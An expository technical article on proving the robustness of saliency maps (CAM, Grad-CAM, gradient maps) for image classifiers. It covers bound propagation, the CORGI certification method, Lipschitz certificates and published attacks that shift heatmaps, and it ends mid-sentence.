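# Certified robustness of saliency maps for image classifiers

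## Heatmaps, perturbations and what a certificate promises

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a label, such as the type of a traffic sign. Most classifiers are neural networks, whose learned weights give no readable reason for a label. A saliency map is a heatmap meant to supply one by scoring each pixel or image region by its importance to the classifier's output. Researchers who work on the certified robustness of saliency maps try to prove how much an image must change before different pixels can become the most important in the map.

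Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a "no entry" sign, a white bar on a red disc, and its heatmap is hottest on the white bar, which sets this sign apart from the others. Someone then changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see. The label is still "no entry", but the heatmap is now hottest somewhere else. An engineer who checks the network by its heatmaps would pass it on the first image and reject it on the second.

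*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the map of one such sign can move. It tracked the map's 15 highest-scoring positions while an attack algorithm searched for damaging changes to the image. When no pixel value could change by more than 0.002, 14 of the 15 remained among the highest-scoring; with a limit of 0.07, only 3 did. The attack could also change the label, so these counts measure only changes in the map. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) required the label to stay the same and still obtained dramatically different heatmaps on ordinary photographs.

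Newer models have the same weakness. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they report that the label probabilities changed by at most 0.004, but the top regions before and after the attack shared only 45 to 55% of their union, so roughly 60 to 70% of the original top regions remained. The attack did much less damage on another collection, Flickr30k, where the two sets shared 73 to 87% of their union.

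Tests of this kind can show that a map is fragile but not that it is stable, since a better attack may succeed where the last one failed. Li, Xie and Li (2020) give this reason for seeking proofs in *SoK*, their survey of certified robustness for labels, noting that attackers could often adapt and break defences that had only passed tests. A proof covers every perturbation up to the stated size, including those nobody has thought of. This matters most when someone acts on the map, like the doctor in Ghorbani and colleagues' example who uses it to choose a biopsy site.

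### From pixels to a heatmap

A convolutional network receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and slides small grids of weights, called filters, across it. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds the products, so the result is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The results for one filter, laid out by position, form a feature map. Usually a step called ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero. Later layers run their filters over the feature maps of earlier layers, so they respond to larger, more complicated patterns. Gu and colleagues trained a small network of this type on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has more than 50,000 images of signs in 43 classes. Its last convolutional layer turns an image of 48×48 pixels into 16 feature maps of 24×24 positions.

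Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, made an explanation out of such maps. In their networks the last convolutional layer feeds a step called global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to a single number, its average. A final layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these averages, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Write f_k(x,y) for the value of feature map k at position (x,y), and w_k for the weight that the final layer gives to that map for the predicted class. The class activation map (CAM) is

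M(x,y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x,y).

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 2 and −1. A position where their values are 3 and 1 gets a score of 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. Summing M over all positions gives the class score (up to a constant factor), so a CAM divides the class score among positions in the image. This explains how the map can change while the label stays the same. If a perturbation takes some score away from the white bar and adds the same amount to the background, the class score doesn't change.

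*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) had earlier proposed a map that needs no particular final layers. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A network's score is far from such a sum overall, but near any given image it can be approximated by one, whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixel values. The gradient map scores each pixel by the size of its derivative, taking the largest of the three colour values. One backward pass through the network, from the score to the pixels, computes all the derivatives.

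Derivatives can change quickly where the score hardly changes. For a single-layer model with output H(⟨w, x⟩), *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) gives the gradient map as H′(⟨w, x⟩)·w, so the map's stability depends on how sharply H curves and how large w is. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a ReLU network's score is piecewise linear in the pixels while its gradient map is piecewise constant, so a small step from one piece to the next barely alters the score but makes the map jump. Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement that averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, is also vulnerable to this instability. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) is among the continuing attempts to fix it.

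Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes something from both methods. It is again a weighted sum of the last layer's feature maps, but the weight of each map is the derivative of the class score with respect to the values in that map, averaged over all positions. A ReLU then removes negative totals, which probably belong to other classes. These weights can be computed for any convolutional network, and on a network with CAM's special final layers they match CAM's own weights, again up to a constant factor. Requiring those layers can reduce accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues report a classification error of 33.4% for the CAM version of VGG-16, against 30.4% for the original network. But CAM needs only a forward pass, which is an advantage for proofs because they don't have to track derivatives.

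### The size of a perturbation

Certificates measure a perturbation by a norm, and two norms matter here. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image of n values they obey

ℓ∞ ≤ ℓ2 ≤ √n · ℓ∞,

because the sum of squares contains the largest squared change and has n terms, none of them larger. The left side is an equality when a single value changes, the right side when all values change by the same amount.

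Radii from papers that use different norms cannot be compared directly. An image of 48×48 pixels with three colours has n = 6,912 values, and √n is about 83.1. A guarantee against every change of ℓ2 length up to R therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/83.1. Gu and colleagues proved for their "no entry" sign that the top 15 positions stay the same under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.0009. An ℓ2 guarantee would need a radius of 0.075 to cover the same changes. Conversely, an ℓ∞ guarantee of 0.0009 alone implies an ℓ2 guarantee of only 0.0009.

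If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. The proven 0.0009 is less than a quarter of one level, and the 0.07 at which the attack displaced 12 of the 15 positions is about 18 levels.

### Certified, true and attack radius

Fix an image, a network and a property of the map, for instance that the same 15 positions stay on top. The true radius r* is the largest perturbation size within which the property in fact holds. A proof supplies a certified radius r, within which it must hold. An attack that breaks the property supplies an attack radius, the size of the perturbation it found. Hence

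r ≤ r* ≤ attack radius.

For the "no entry" sign, the proof holds up to a radius of 0.0009, and the attack succeeds at 0.002 by making one of the 15 positions drop out, so r* lies between the two. A failed attack gives no bound on r*, because a better search might have succeeded.

Computing r* exactly usually takes too long. Even the simpler problem of deciding whether a ReLU network's label can change is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves it in general in time polynomial in the network's size. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, mention an exact solver that can take a few hours on one input to a network of 300 hidden neurons. They computed lower bounds instead, which on small networks came within a factor of two to three of the exact radius and were more than 10,000 times faster to compute. For saliency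 maps, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, also consider the exact worst case likely intractable and certify a lower bound.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a radius at which the property fails. A sound method can still fail to certify a map that is stable. Li and colleagues note, for labels, that a failure to certify can mean either that a damaging perturbation exists or that the method is too loose to rule one out. Fast methods are loose because they discard information. Suppose one position scores 6.0 and another 5.5, and the method bounds each score's movement at 0.4. The first score then lies between 5.6 and 6.4 and the second between 5.1 and 5.9. These ranges overlap, so the method cannot rule out a swap. But if both scores depend on the same feature and always rise and fall together, the gap of 0.5 never closes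 and the order cannot change. A method that keeps only the two ranges cannot detect this.

### Four promises about one map

Most certificates concern the top-k set, the positions of the k highest-scoring pixels regardless of order. Levine and colleagues justify looking at ranks by noting that software nearly always rescales a saliency map before displaying it, so the absolute scores mean little. "The top-k set is stable" can refer to several guarantees of different strength. A map of nine positions with k = 3 is enough to show how they differ.

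| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | A: 9.0 | B: 7.5 | C: 2.0 |
| **Centre** | D: 6.0 | E: 5.5 | F: 1.5 |
| **Bottom** | G: 3.0 | H: 1.0 | I: 0.5 |

The top-3 set is A, B and D, with E close behind. The strictest guarantee is that this set stays the same under every allowed perturbation. Gu and colleagues certify this, and also a relaxed version in which the original top-k set only has to lie inside the new top-k2 set, where k2 is larger than k. With k2 = 4, D and E may change places without violating the guarantee. Levine and colleagues certify a minimum top-k overlap, which is the share of the original top-k set that remains in the top-k set after the perturbation. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately as important or unimportant, and abstain where they can guarantee neither.

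Now suppose that a proof limits how far any score can move, and that nothing else is known about the scores. What can be promised depends on the limit:

| Largest possible move of any score | Same top-3 set | Old top 3 inside new top 4 | Minimum overlap | Status of each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | yes | 3 of 3 | A, B, D important; the rest unimportant |
| 0.4 | no | yes | 2 of 3 | A, B important; D, E open; the rest unimportant |
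| 1.2 | no | yes | 2 of 3 | A important; B, D, E open; the rest unimportant |

The overlap figure is the same in the second and third rows, although the map is less certain in the third. At 0.4 only D can lose its place, while at 1.2 either B or D can. The pixel-by-pixel certificate reflects this difference. Anani and colleagues object to image-level measures because a single number cannot show which pixels are robust and a few unstable pixels can drag it down.

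The relaxed promise also guarantees a minimum overlap between the old and new top k. If the old top k all lie in the new top k2, at most k2 − k of them can have left the new top k, so at least 2k − k2 remain. For k = 15 and k2 = 20, that is 10 positions. A minimum overlap does not imply the relaxed promise, because it does not limit how far a displaced position can fall. If the only guarantee is that 2 of the top 3 remain, D could drop to last place.

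### The label and the confidence level

None of these certificates guarantees that the label stays the same. CORGI, the certification method of Gu and colleagues, bounds the map using the final-layer weights of the class predicted for the original image. If a perturbation changes the prediction, the user will see the map for a different class, which the certificate does not cover. The remedy is to compute a certified radius for the label too and use the smaller of the two. Gu and colleagues found that the map's radius was almost always the smaller one, so this would seldom reduce the certified radius. Even together, the two certificates do not establish whether the map is faithful, that is, whether it shows what the classifier relied on.

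CORGI's proof is deterministic, so if it certifies a radius, the property holds everywhere within it. Levine et al. and Anani et al. instead use randomized smoothing, which certifies a map averaged over random noise added to the image. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a large network, so they estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies, and an unlucky draw can make a certificate wrong. Their guarantees therefore hold with a stated confidence, such as 95%. At that level, the random draw has at most a 5% chance of producing a wrong certificate, while a correct certificate covers every perturbation within its radius. Someone who certifies 1,000 images separately at 95% confidence could get up to 50 wrong certificates on average, with no way to tell which ones are wrong.

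## Certifying a class activation map layer by layer

CORGI, short for Certifiably prOvable Robustness Guarantees for Interpretability mapping, was the first method to prove a robustness radius for class activation maps. Gu and colleagues presented it in 2020 at a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning for autonomous driving and posted the paper again in 2023. For a trial radius δ, CORGI first computes lower and upper bounds on the score of every position in the map, over all images within ℓ∞ distance δ of the original. It then uses these bounds to check whether any position outside the top k could overtake one inside, and searches for the largest δ at which the bounds rule this out.

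CORGI's first stage relies on a method for certifying labels that Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *CNN-Cert*. The second stage uses only the limits from the first, so the size of the certified radius depends heavily on how tight those limits are.

### Intervals and straight lines

The simplest kind of bound propagation assigns an interval to each value in the network. If an input lies between 1 and 3, then −2 times that input lies between −6 and −2. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule for a weighted sum. Multiplying each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adding the products, gives the lower limit of the sum. Using the opposite limits gives the upper limit.

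Intervals are cheap to compute, but they keep no record of how two values depend on the same input. Take a toy network with one input t between −1 and 1, two hidden values

y₁ = t + 2 and y₂ = 2t + 1,

and the output f = ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂). Here y₁ runs from 1 to 3 and y₂ from −1 to 3. After the ReLU the intervals are 1 to 3 and 0 to 3, so f must lie between −2 and 3. Its true range is only 0 to 1.5. The limit of −2 pairs the smallest y₁, which occurs at t = −1, with the largest y₂, which occurs at t = 1, and no single input produces both.

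Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by enclosing each activation between two straight lines instead of two numbers. Suppose y lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns y itself, and if u is at most 0 it returns 0, so in both cases one line describes it exactly. Only when l is negative and u positive does the graph bend inside the range. For that case, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, use the lines

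a·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l), with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two end points of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope a from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. The area between the lower line and the graph is a·l²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − a)·u²/2 to the right. The total is smallest at a = 1 if u is at least |l|, and at a = 0 otherwise, so Zhang and colleagues pick one of these two slopes for each neuron. Fast-Lin, an earlier method by Weng and colleagues, uses the same slope for both lines. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, Boopathy and colleagues certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0491 with the adaptive slopes and 0.0406 with Fast-Lin.

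In the toy network, y₂ has l = −1 and u = 3. Its lower line is therefore y₂ itself, and its upper line is 0.75(y₂ + 1). Written in terms of t, these are 2t + 1 and 1.5t + 1.5. Since y₁ is never negative, its ReLU is exactly t + 2. For the upper limit of f, subtract the lower line:

f ≤ (t + 2) − (2t + 1) = 1 − t ≤ 2.

For the lower limit, subtract the upper line:

f ≥ (t + 2) − (1.5t + 1.5) = 0.5 − 0.5t ≥ 0.

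The lines give a range of 0 to 2, while the true range is 0 to 1.5 and intervals give −2 to 3. The range from the lines is tighter than the interval range because t stays in the formulas until the end, so part of it cancels.

### From the last layer back to the pixels

CNN-Cert applies the same procedure to every value in a convolutional network. Let Φʳ stand for the output of the r-th convolutional layer before its activation, Wʳ for the layer's filters, bʳ for its constants and σ for the activation function. Then

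Φʳ = Wʳ ∗ σ(Φʳ⁻¹) + bʳ,

where ∗ is the sliding multiply-and-add of a convolution. To bound this from above, replace σ by its upper line wherever the weight in front of it is positive, and by its lower line wherever the weight is negative. The result is again a weighted sum, but now of Φʳ⁻¹ itself:

Φʳ ≤ A ∗ Φʳ⁻¹ + B.

The slopes of the lines end up in A and their offsets in B. Since Φʳ⁻¹ is in turn a convolution of activations from the layer before, the same replacement works again, and so on back to the image x:

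A_L ∗ x + B_L ≤ Φʳ(x) ≤ A_U ∗ x + B_U.

It remains to find the largest value of the right-hand side over all images within distance ε of the original image x₀. For a linear function this has a closed form. If ε limits the ℓp norm of the perturbation, the maximum is

A_U ∗ x₀ + B_U + ε‖A_U‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the ℓ∞ norm, q = 1, so the last term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The worst perturbation raises pixel values with positive coefficients by ε and lowers those with negative coefficients by ε. The toy bound 1 − t has the single coefficient −1, so with ε = 1 around t = 0 its maximum is 1 + 1 = 2, as before.

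The lines for a layer depend on the limits l and u of its inputs, which CNN-Cert has to compute first. It treats each layer in turn as if it were the last, finds its range with the formula above, and uses that range to draw the lines for the next activation. The ranges in the first layer are exact because no activation comes before it. Later ranges may be too wide, which makes the lines looser, so the error tends to grow with depth. The ranges also depend on ε, so the final limits are not linear in ε, even though ε appears as a simple factor in the formula. Finding the largest certifiable radius therefore requires a numerical search.

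CNN-Cert, by Boopathy and colleagues, saves time by using the structure of convolutions. Each value in a feature map depends only on a patch of the image, so the method needs coefficients for that patch alone. Earlier tools first converted the convolution into a fully connected layer, which made their running time grow with the sixth power of the image's side length. CNN-Cert's running time grows with only the square of the side length, but with the sixth power of the number of layers, compared with the square for the converted network. In the team's tests, CNN-Cert was up to 17 times faster than Fast-Lin. But on an eight-layer network with 20 filters per layer, it took about 420 seconds per bound and was slower than a version of Fast-Lin that skips zero weights.

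Several other parts of a network add no error of their own. Once training is over, batch normalisation just multiplies and shifts a layer's values. A residual block adds its input back to its output, which adds 1 to the matching coefficients. Dropout, which switches off random values during training, is not used afterwards.

Max pooling does add error. It keeps only the largest value in each small patch, and CORGI's traffic-sign network has such a layer after its second convolution. Suppose n inputs x_i lie between l_i and u_i and any of them could be the largest. CNN-Cert then uses the upper bound

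max(x₁, …, x_n) ≤ γ + Σ_i (u_i − γ)/(u_i − l_i) · (x_i − l_i).

The constant γ is the value that makes the coefficients add up to 1, clamped to the interval from the largest l_i to the smallest u_i.

To prove the inequality, it is enough to check the corners of the allowed box, where every input is at one of its two limits, because the right side minus the left side is concave and so is smallest at a corner. If all inputs are at their lower limits, the right side equals γ, which is at least the largest l_i. If some are at their upper limits, the right side is γ plus the sum of (u_i − γ) over those inputs. None of these terms is negative, so the total is at least the largest of those u_i.

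For two inputs with ranges 0 to 2 and 1 to 3, γ is 1.5 and the upper bound is 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.75. The lower bound is 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂, which is valid because a weighted average of the inputs can't exceed their maximum. The two bounds are 0.75 apart everywhere. The upper bound equals the maximum only at the corners (2, 1) and (0, 3).

### How much the enclosure loses

On very small networks, an exact solver can measure how far the certified radius falls below the true one. For a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, Boopathy and colleagues report an average true ℓ∞ radius of 0.0830 for the label. CNN-Cert certified 0.0371, less than half the true radius, while the best attack needed 0.0871, about 5% more than the true radius. Nearly all of the gap between the certified radius and the attack was therefore due to the looseness of the certificate.

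No exact radius is available for the larger networks, but the gap between the certified radius and the attack radius widens quickly. On the four-layer digit network, the attack radius was three times the certified one (0.1488 against 0.0491). On an eight-layer network with 20 filters per layer, it was almost twelve times the certified one. On a seven-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, CNN-Cert certified a radius of 0.0003, while the attack radius was 0.4773. Each radius is an average over ten images. The attacks may also be weaker on larger networks, so the ratios don't measure the proof's error alone.

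A comparison by Boopathy and colleagues is relevant to CORGI's choice of network. They tested LeNet, a classic small network, with and without its pooling layers. Removing pooling more than doubled the certified radius, from 0.0120 to 0.0273, but reduced the attack radius from 0.1705 to 0.1240. The version with pooling was apparently no easier to attack, so its smaller certified radius is probably due more to loose pooling bounds than to real fragility.

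### Limits on the map

CNN-Cert leaves CORGI with a range for every value in the last convolutional layer. Number the feature maps by j, since k is needed for the top-k set, and let l_j(p) and u_j(p) be the limits on feature map j at position p. In this notation the map's score at p is Σ_j w_j f_j(p), and the sign rule for intervals gives its limits:

L(p) = Σ_{w_j > 0} w_j l_j(p) + Σ_{w_j < 0} w_j u_j(p)

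U(p) = Σ_{w_j > 0} w_j u_j(p) + Σ_{w_j < 0} w_j l_j(p).

The score falls when features with positive weights decrease or features with negative weights increase.

Take two feature maps with class weights 2 and −1. At position A the features are 3 and 1, and at position B they are 2 and 1, so the scores are 5 and 3. If a perturbation can move each feature by up to t in either direction, then

L(A) = 2(3 − t) − (1 + t) = 5 − 3t,

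U(B) = 2(2 + t) − (1 − t) = 3 + 3t.

A stays ahead as long as 5 − 3t is at least 3 + 3t, which holds up to t = 1/3, where both scores could be exactly 4. This limit applies to how far the features move. To turn it into a limit on the pixels, CORGI needs CNN-Cert to find the largest δ that keeps the features within such ranges.

Gu and colleagues define L and U as the exact minimum and maximum of the score, but their formulas compute only a lower bound on the minimum and an upper bound on the maximum. The certificate is still valid because it needs only these bounds. However, CORGI loses information by reducing CNN-Cert's linear bounds, which relate each feature to the pixels, to intervals before it combines the features. It then compares A and B using two separate intervals, although neighbouring positions depend on overlapping patches of the image and their scores often change together.

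The loss can be large even in a simple case. Suppose the second feature stays fixed and one pixel value changes by d, which raises the first feature by d at A and by d/2 at B. The scores are then 5 + 2d at A and 3 + d at B. For changes of up to δ, separate limits give a minimum of 5 − 2δ at A and a maximum of 3 + δ at B, so they certify the order up to δ = 2/3. The difference between the scores is 2 + d, which stays non-negative for changes of up to δ = 2.

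This can be fixed by treating the difference of the two scores as an output of the network and bounding it directly. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this for labels by subtracting the last layer's weights for one class from those for the other and propagating bounds for the result. The same method works for a CAM because each of its scores is a linear function of the last feature maps, and linear bound propagation adds no error for compositions of linear functions, as Boetius and colleagues point out. But it requires many more comparisons. The traffic-sign map has 24×24 = 576 positions, so with k = 15 there are 15 · 561 = 8,415 pairs of one position inside the set and one outside, whereas CORGI needs only 576 pairs of limits.

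### The test and the search

Let T be the top-k set of the original map. CORGI certifies the radius δ if

min_{p in T} L(p) ≥ max_{q not in T} U(q),

that is, if the smallest lower limit inside the set is at least the largest upper limit outside it. The proof is one chain of inequalities. For any image within δ of the original, let M′ be its map, p any position in T and q any position outside. Then

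M′(p) ≥ L(p) ≥ min L ≥ max U ≥ U(q) ≥ M′(q).

If the test holds, no position outside the top-k set can score higher than one inside it, so the set stays the same. An exact tie is possible if the test holds with equality, and a strict inequality would exclude it. The result depends on the inside position with the smallest lower limit and the outside position with the largest upper limit, even if no single perturbation could push both to their limits at once.

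At δ = 0 the limits equal the scores themselves and the test always passes. As δ grows, the limits spread apart, and at some point they close the gap between the k-th and the (k+1)-th score. CORGI locates this point by binary search:

1. Compute the original map and its top-k set. Set the lower end of the search to 0 and the upper end to 1.
2. Take the midpoint δ of the two ends.
3. Run CNN-Cert at δ and compute L and U for every position.
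4. If the test passes, raise the lower end to δ. If it fails, reduce the upper end to δ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then return the lower end.

The pseudocode that Gu and colleagues print, in both the 2020 and the 2023 version, swaps the two branches of step 4 and returns the upper end. The text next to it also describes a search for the smallest certifiable radius, but it should say the largest, since a radius of 0 always passes. Suppose the largest certifiable radius is 0.0009, as for the "no entry" sign. In the printed version, the test fails at 0.5, the lower end rises to 0.5, the test fails again at 0.75, and so on until the procedure returns 1. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that result would wrongly certify the top 15 positions against every possible image. For a map that was stable up to 0.5, the printed version would return a number close to 0. The corrected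 search fails at 0.5, 0.25 and so on down to 0.00098, passes at 0.00049, and then closes in on 0.0009 from both sides.

The error does not affect the theorem, and the reported radius of 0.0009 cannot have come from the printed procedure, so the experiments must have used a correct one. Attacks are an easy way to check for such errors, because no attack can succeed within a valid certified radius. When Gu and colleagues ran their attacks at 0.0009, all 15 positions stayed in the set.

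Gu and colleagues justify the binary search by saying that CNN-Cert's limits only widen as δ grows. This may not hold exactly with adaptive lower lines, since a line deep in the network can switch between slope 0 and slope 1 as its range changes. The certificate is still valid, because any δ that passes the test is proven independently, along with every smaller radius. At worst, the search could return a smaller radius than it might otherwise have found.

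### Letting positions slip a few places

When the k-th and (k+1)-th scores are almost equal, a tiny perturbation can swap them, so the strict certificate shrinks to nearly nothing even though the map hardly changes. The relaxed certificate guarantees only that the old top k positions, T, stay within the new top k₂. Its test compares the smallest lower limit in T with the (k₂ − k + 1)-th largest upper limit outside T, instead of the largest.

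To see why this is enough, let c be that upper limit. At most k₂ − k outside positions have an upper limit above c, so only those can score above c. If the test passes, every position in T scores at least c, so at most k₂ − k outside positions can rank above any given position in T. The other k − 1 members of T might also rank above it, for a total of at most k₂ − 1, so it ranks k₂-th or better. When k₂ = k, this is the strict test again.

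In the nine-position map of the previous section, if no score can move by more than 0.4, the smallest lower limit in the top 3 is 5.6 and the two largest upper limits outside it are 5.9 and 3.4. The strict test fails because 5.6 is less than 5.9, but the test for k₂ = 4 passes because it compares 5.6 with 3.4 instead. The same binary search then finds the largest radius. Gu and colleagues varied k₂ for only one image, where the first few extra places enlarged the radius considerably and further ones added little.

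### A certificate from the Lipschitz constant

Gu and colleagues prove a third certificate that does work with differences of scores. For a position p in the top-k set and a position q outside it, let g(x) = M(p) − M(q), the lead of p over q in the map of image x. The local Lipschitz constant C(δ) is the smallest number for which

|g(x₁) − g(x₂)| ≤ C(δ) · ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞

holds for all pairs of images within δ of the original. It measures how fast the lead can change in that region. If x′ is an image within δ of the original x, then

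g(x′) ≥ g(x) − C(δ) · ‖x′ − x‖∞,

and the right side is non-negative as long as the perturbation is no larger than g(x)/C(δ). The smallest such ratio over all pairs p and q,

r = min g(x)/C(δ),

protects the entire top-k set, but only within the region where the constant is valid. The theorem therefore requires δ to be at least r. If δ is smaller, the proof covers perturbations up to δ and no further.

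Suppose the only pair that matters has a lead of 2, and the constant for δ = 0.01 is 50. The ratio r is 2/50 = 0.04, but the constant bounds the slope only up to 0.01, so the certified radius is 0.01. Over the larger region δ = 0.05, the constant may rise to 80. Then r is 0.025, which lies inside the region, so the certified radius is 0.025. In general, the certified radius is the smaller of r and δ. Enlarging the region can only increase the constant and reduce r, so the best δ is the one where r = δ.

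Gu and colleagues expected this certificate to beat CORGI once tight constants were available, but they didn't test it because the existing methods for computing them were either very loose or very slow. The simplest method multiplies the norms of the layers. Boopathy and colleagues used such constants to certify labels and obtained a radius of 0.0002 on a four-layer network, compared with 0.0491 for CNN-Cert on the same network.

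*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has since produced tighter constants by applying linear bounds to the network's derivatives. On a tiny network where an exact solver gave a constant of 12.13, its bound was 12.28, compared with 24.31 for the layer-by-layer product. On a four-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its bound was about 18,600 and took 11 seconds to compute, compared with about 1.7 million for the product. For a six-layer network, its bound was still above a million.

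These constants describe class scores of other networks, so they give only a rough idea of what a CAM would require. But dividing a lead of 1 by 18,600 gives a radius of about 0.00005, far below the one CORGI proved for the "no entry" sign. A CAM would also need a constant for each of its 8,415 pairs, although the method of Shi and colleagues can process several outputs in one batch. Even with an exact constant, the Lipschitz bound is calculated as if the lead fell at its steepest rate all the way to the edge of the region. An exact lower bound on the lead is therefore always at least as good, so bounding the differences directly looks like the more promising improvement.

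### Time, network size and architecture

CORGI takes about one minute per image on the four-layer traffic-sign network. Each step of the binary search runs CNN-Cert in full, and finding a radius between 0 and 1 to four decimal places takes about 14 steps. Gu and colleagues say the method performs well only on small networks and doesn't scale to the images and models of real vehicles. They attribute this to the lack of fast, tight bounds for large convolutional networks. On Tiny ImageNet, CNN-Cert took an hour and a half per image to compute its radius of 0.0003.

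Verification tools have improved greatly since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN, which descends from Zhang and colleagues' method, took first place. It runs linear bound propagation on graphics processors, tunes the bounds by gradient ascent instead of fixing them by a rule, and adds branch and bound. This last technique splits a hard problem into cases in which an unstable ReLU is either on or off. In the toy network, the case y₂ ≤ 0 gives f = t + 2 for t up to −0.5, with values from 1 to 1.5. The case y₂ ≥ 0 gives f = 1 − t, with values from 0 to 1.5. Together they give the exact range of 0 to 1.5, which the linear bounds alone had overestimated. The number of cases can double with every split, so on large networks the tool often has to stop early.

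CORGI's second stage would accept limits from any sound tool. A verifier could also handle the whole problem itself. The competition's standard format describes a violation as a list of alternatives. Here, a violation means that some position outside the top-k set scores higher than some position in it, which can be written as a list of 8,415 linear inequalities. The verifier would then certify the radius, find a perturbed image that changes the top-k set, or run out of time. None of the competition's 25 benchmarks concerned a saliency map, but they included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of its tasks changed only a single pixel.

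Boetius and colleagues have already used branch and bound to prove lower and upper bounds on the exact values of another kind of explanation, SHAP values, which score each input feature by its average contribution across all subsets of the other features. Their bounds help check whether an explanation was computed correctly, whereas CORGI's proof is about whether the explanation holds when the image changes.

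CORGI works only on networks with the final layers that CAM requires, and faster tools would not remove this restriction. Standard residual networks have these layers, so for them the obstacle is loose bounds. AlexNet and the original VGG-16 have several fully connected layers after the convolutions, so they have no CAM to certify unless someone replaces those layers and retrains the network. Grad-CAM works on such networks, but its weights change with the input, so a certificate has to bound them as well.

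## The gap between certificates and attacks

The true radius r* of a class activation map lies somewhere between the radius r that CORGI proves and the radius at which an attack succeeds. The ratio between these two results has two factors:

attack radius / r = (r* / r) · (attack radius / r*).

The factor r*/r measures how loose the proof is, and the other factor measures how far the attack falls short of the best possible attack. While r* is unknown, a ratio of 5 could come from a loose proof and a perfect attack, or from a tight proof and a poor attack.

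### The top-k attack

To get an upper bound, Gu and colleagues adapted an attack that Ghorbani and colleagues had devised in 2017 for gradient maps. Write I(x)_i for the score of pixel i in the map of image x, and B for the k highest-scoring pixels of the original image. The attack maximises

D(x) = −Σ_{i in B} I(x)_i,

which means that it pushes down the total score of the original top k. No pixel value may move by more than ε. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale every map so that its scores add up to 1, so whatever the pixels in B lose goes to other pixels. The procedure is short:

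1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the derivative of D with respect to every pixel value.
3. Raise each pixel value by a small step α if its derivative is positive, and lower it by α if the derivative is negative.
4. Clip the result: if a value is now more than ε away from the original, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Among the images that kept the original label, return the one with the largest D.

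Step 3 uses only the sign of each derivative because the ℓ∞ norm lets every pixel value change independently by up to ε. If D were linear with slopes g, the best perturbation would be ε·sign(g), which would raise D by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Because D is not linear, the attack takes small steps and recomputes the slopes each time. Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 steps of 0.5 grey levels, with limits such as ε = 8. A pixel value reaches that limit after 16 steps in one direction, and the remaining steps can move it back if its derivative changes sign.

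For the gradient map of a ReLU network, step 2 returns zero almost everywhere, because the map is piecewise constant. The attack therefore replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation, the softplus function:

softplus(y) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^{βy}).

The derivative of softplus is 1/(1 + e^{−βy}), which rises gradually from 0 to 1, while the derivative of the ReLU jumps at y = 0. If a perturbation moves y from −0.01 to 0.01, the ReLU's derivative goes from 0 to 1, but the softplus derivative goes from 0.27 to 0.73 if β is 100, and only from 0.475 to 0.525 if β is 10. A small β makes it easier to search for a perturbation, but the smoothed network then differs noticeably from the original. The perturbed image must then be tested on the original ReLU network, and Ghorbani and colleagues confirmed that their images fooled that network too.

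The test used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a compact network. Even random changes of plus or minus 8 grey levels left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000, for all three kinds of map. The attack changed the maps far more, while the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated Gradients maps were the hardest to attack. Another version raised the scores in a region chosen beforehand, and in one image moved the heatmap from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

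### Curvature and dimension

Ghorbani and colleagues traced the fragility of gradient maps to two properties of the networks, non-linearity and the large number of inputs. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For the simplest non-linear score, g(w·x), every entry of the gradient changes by the same relative amount,

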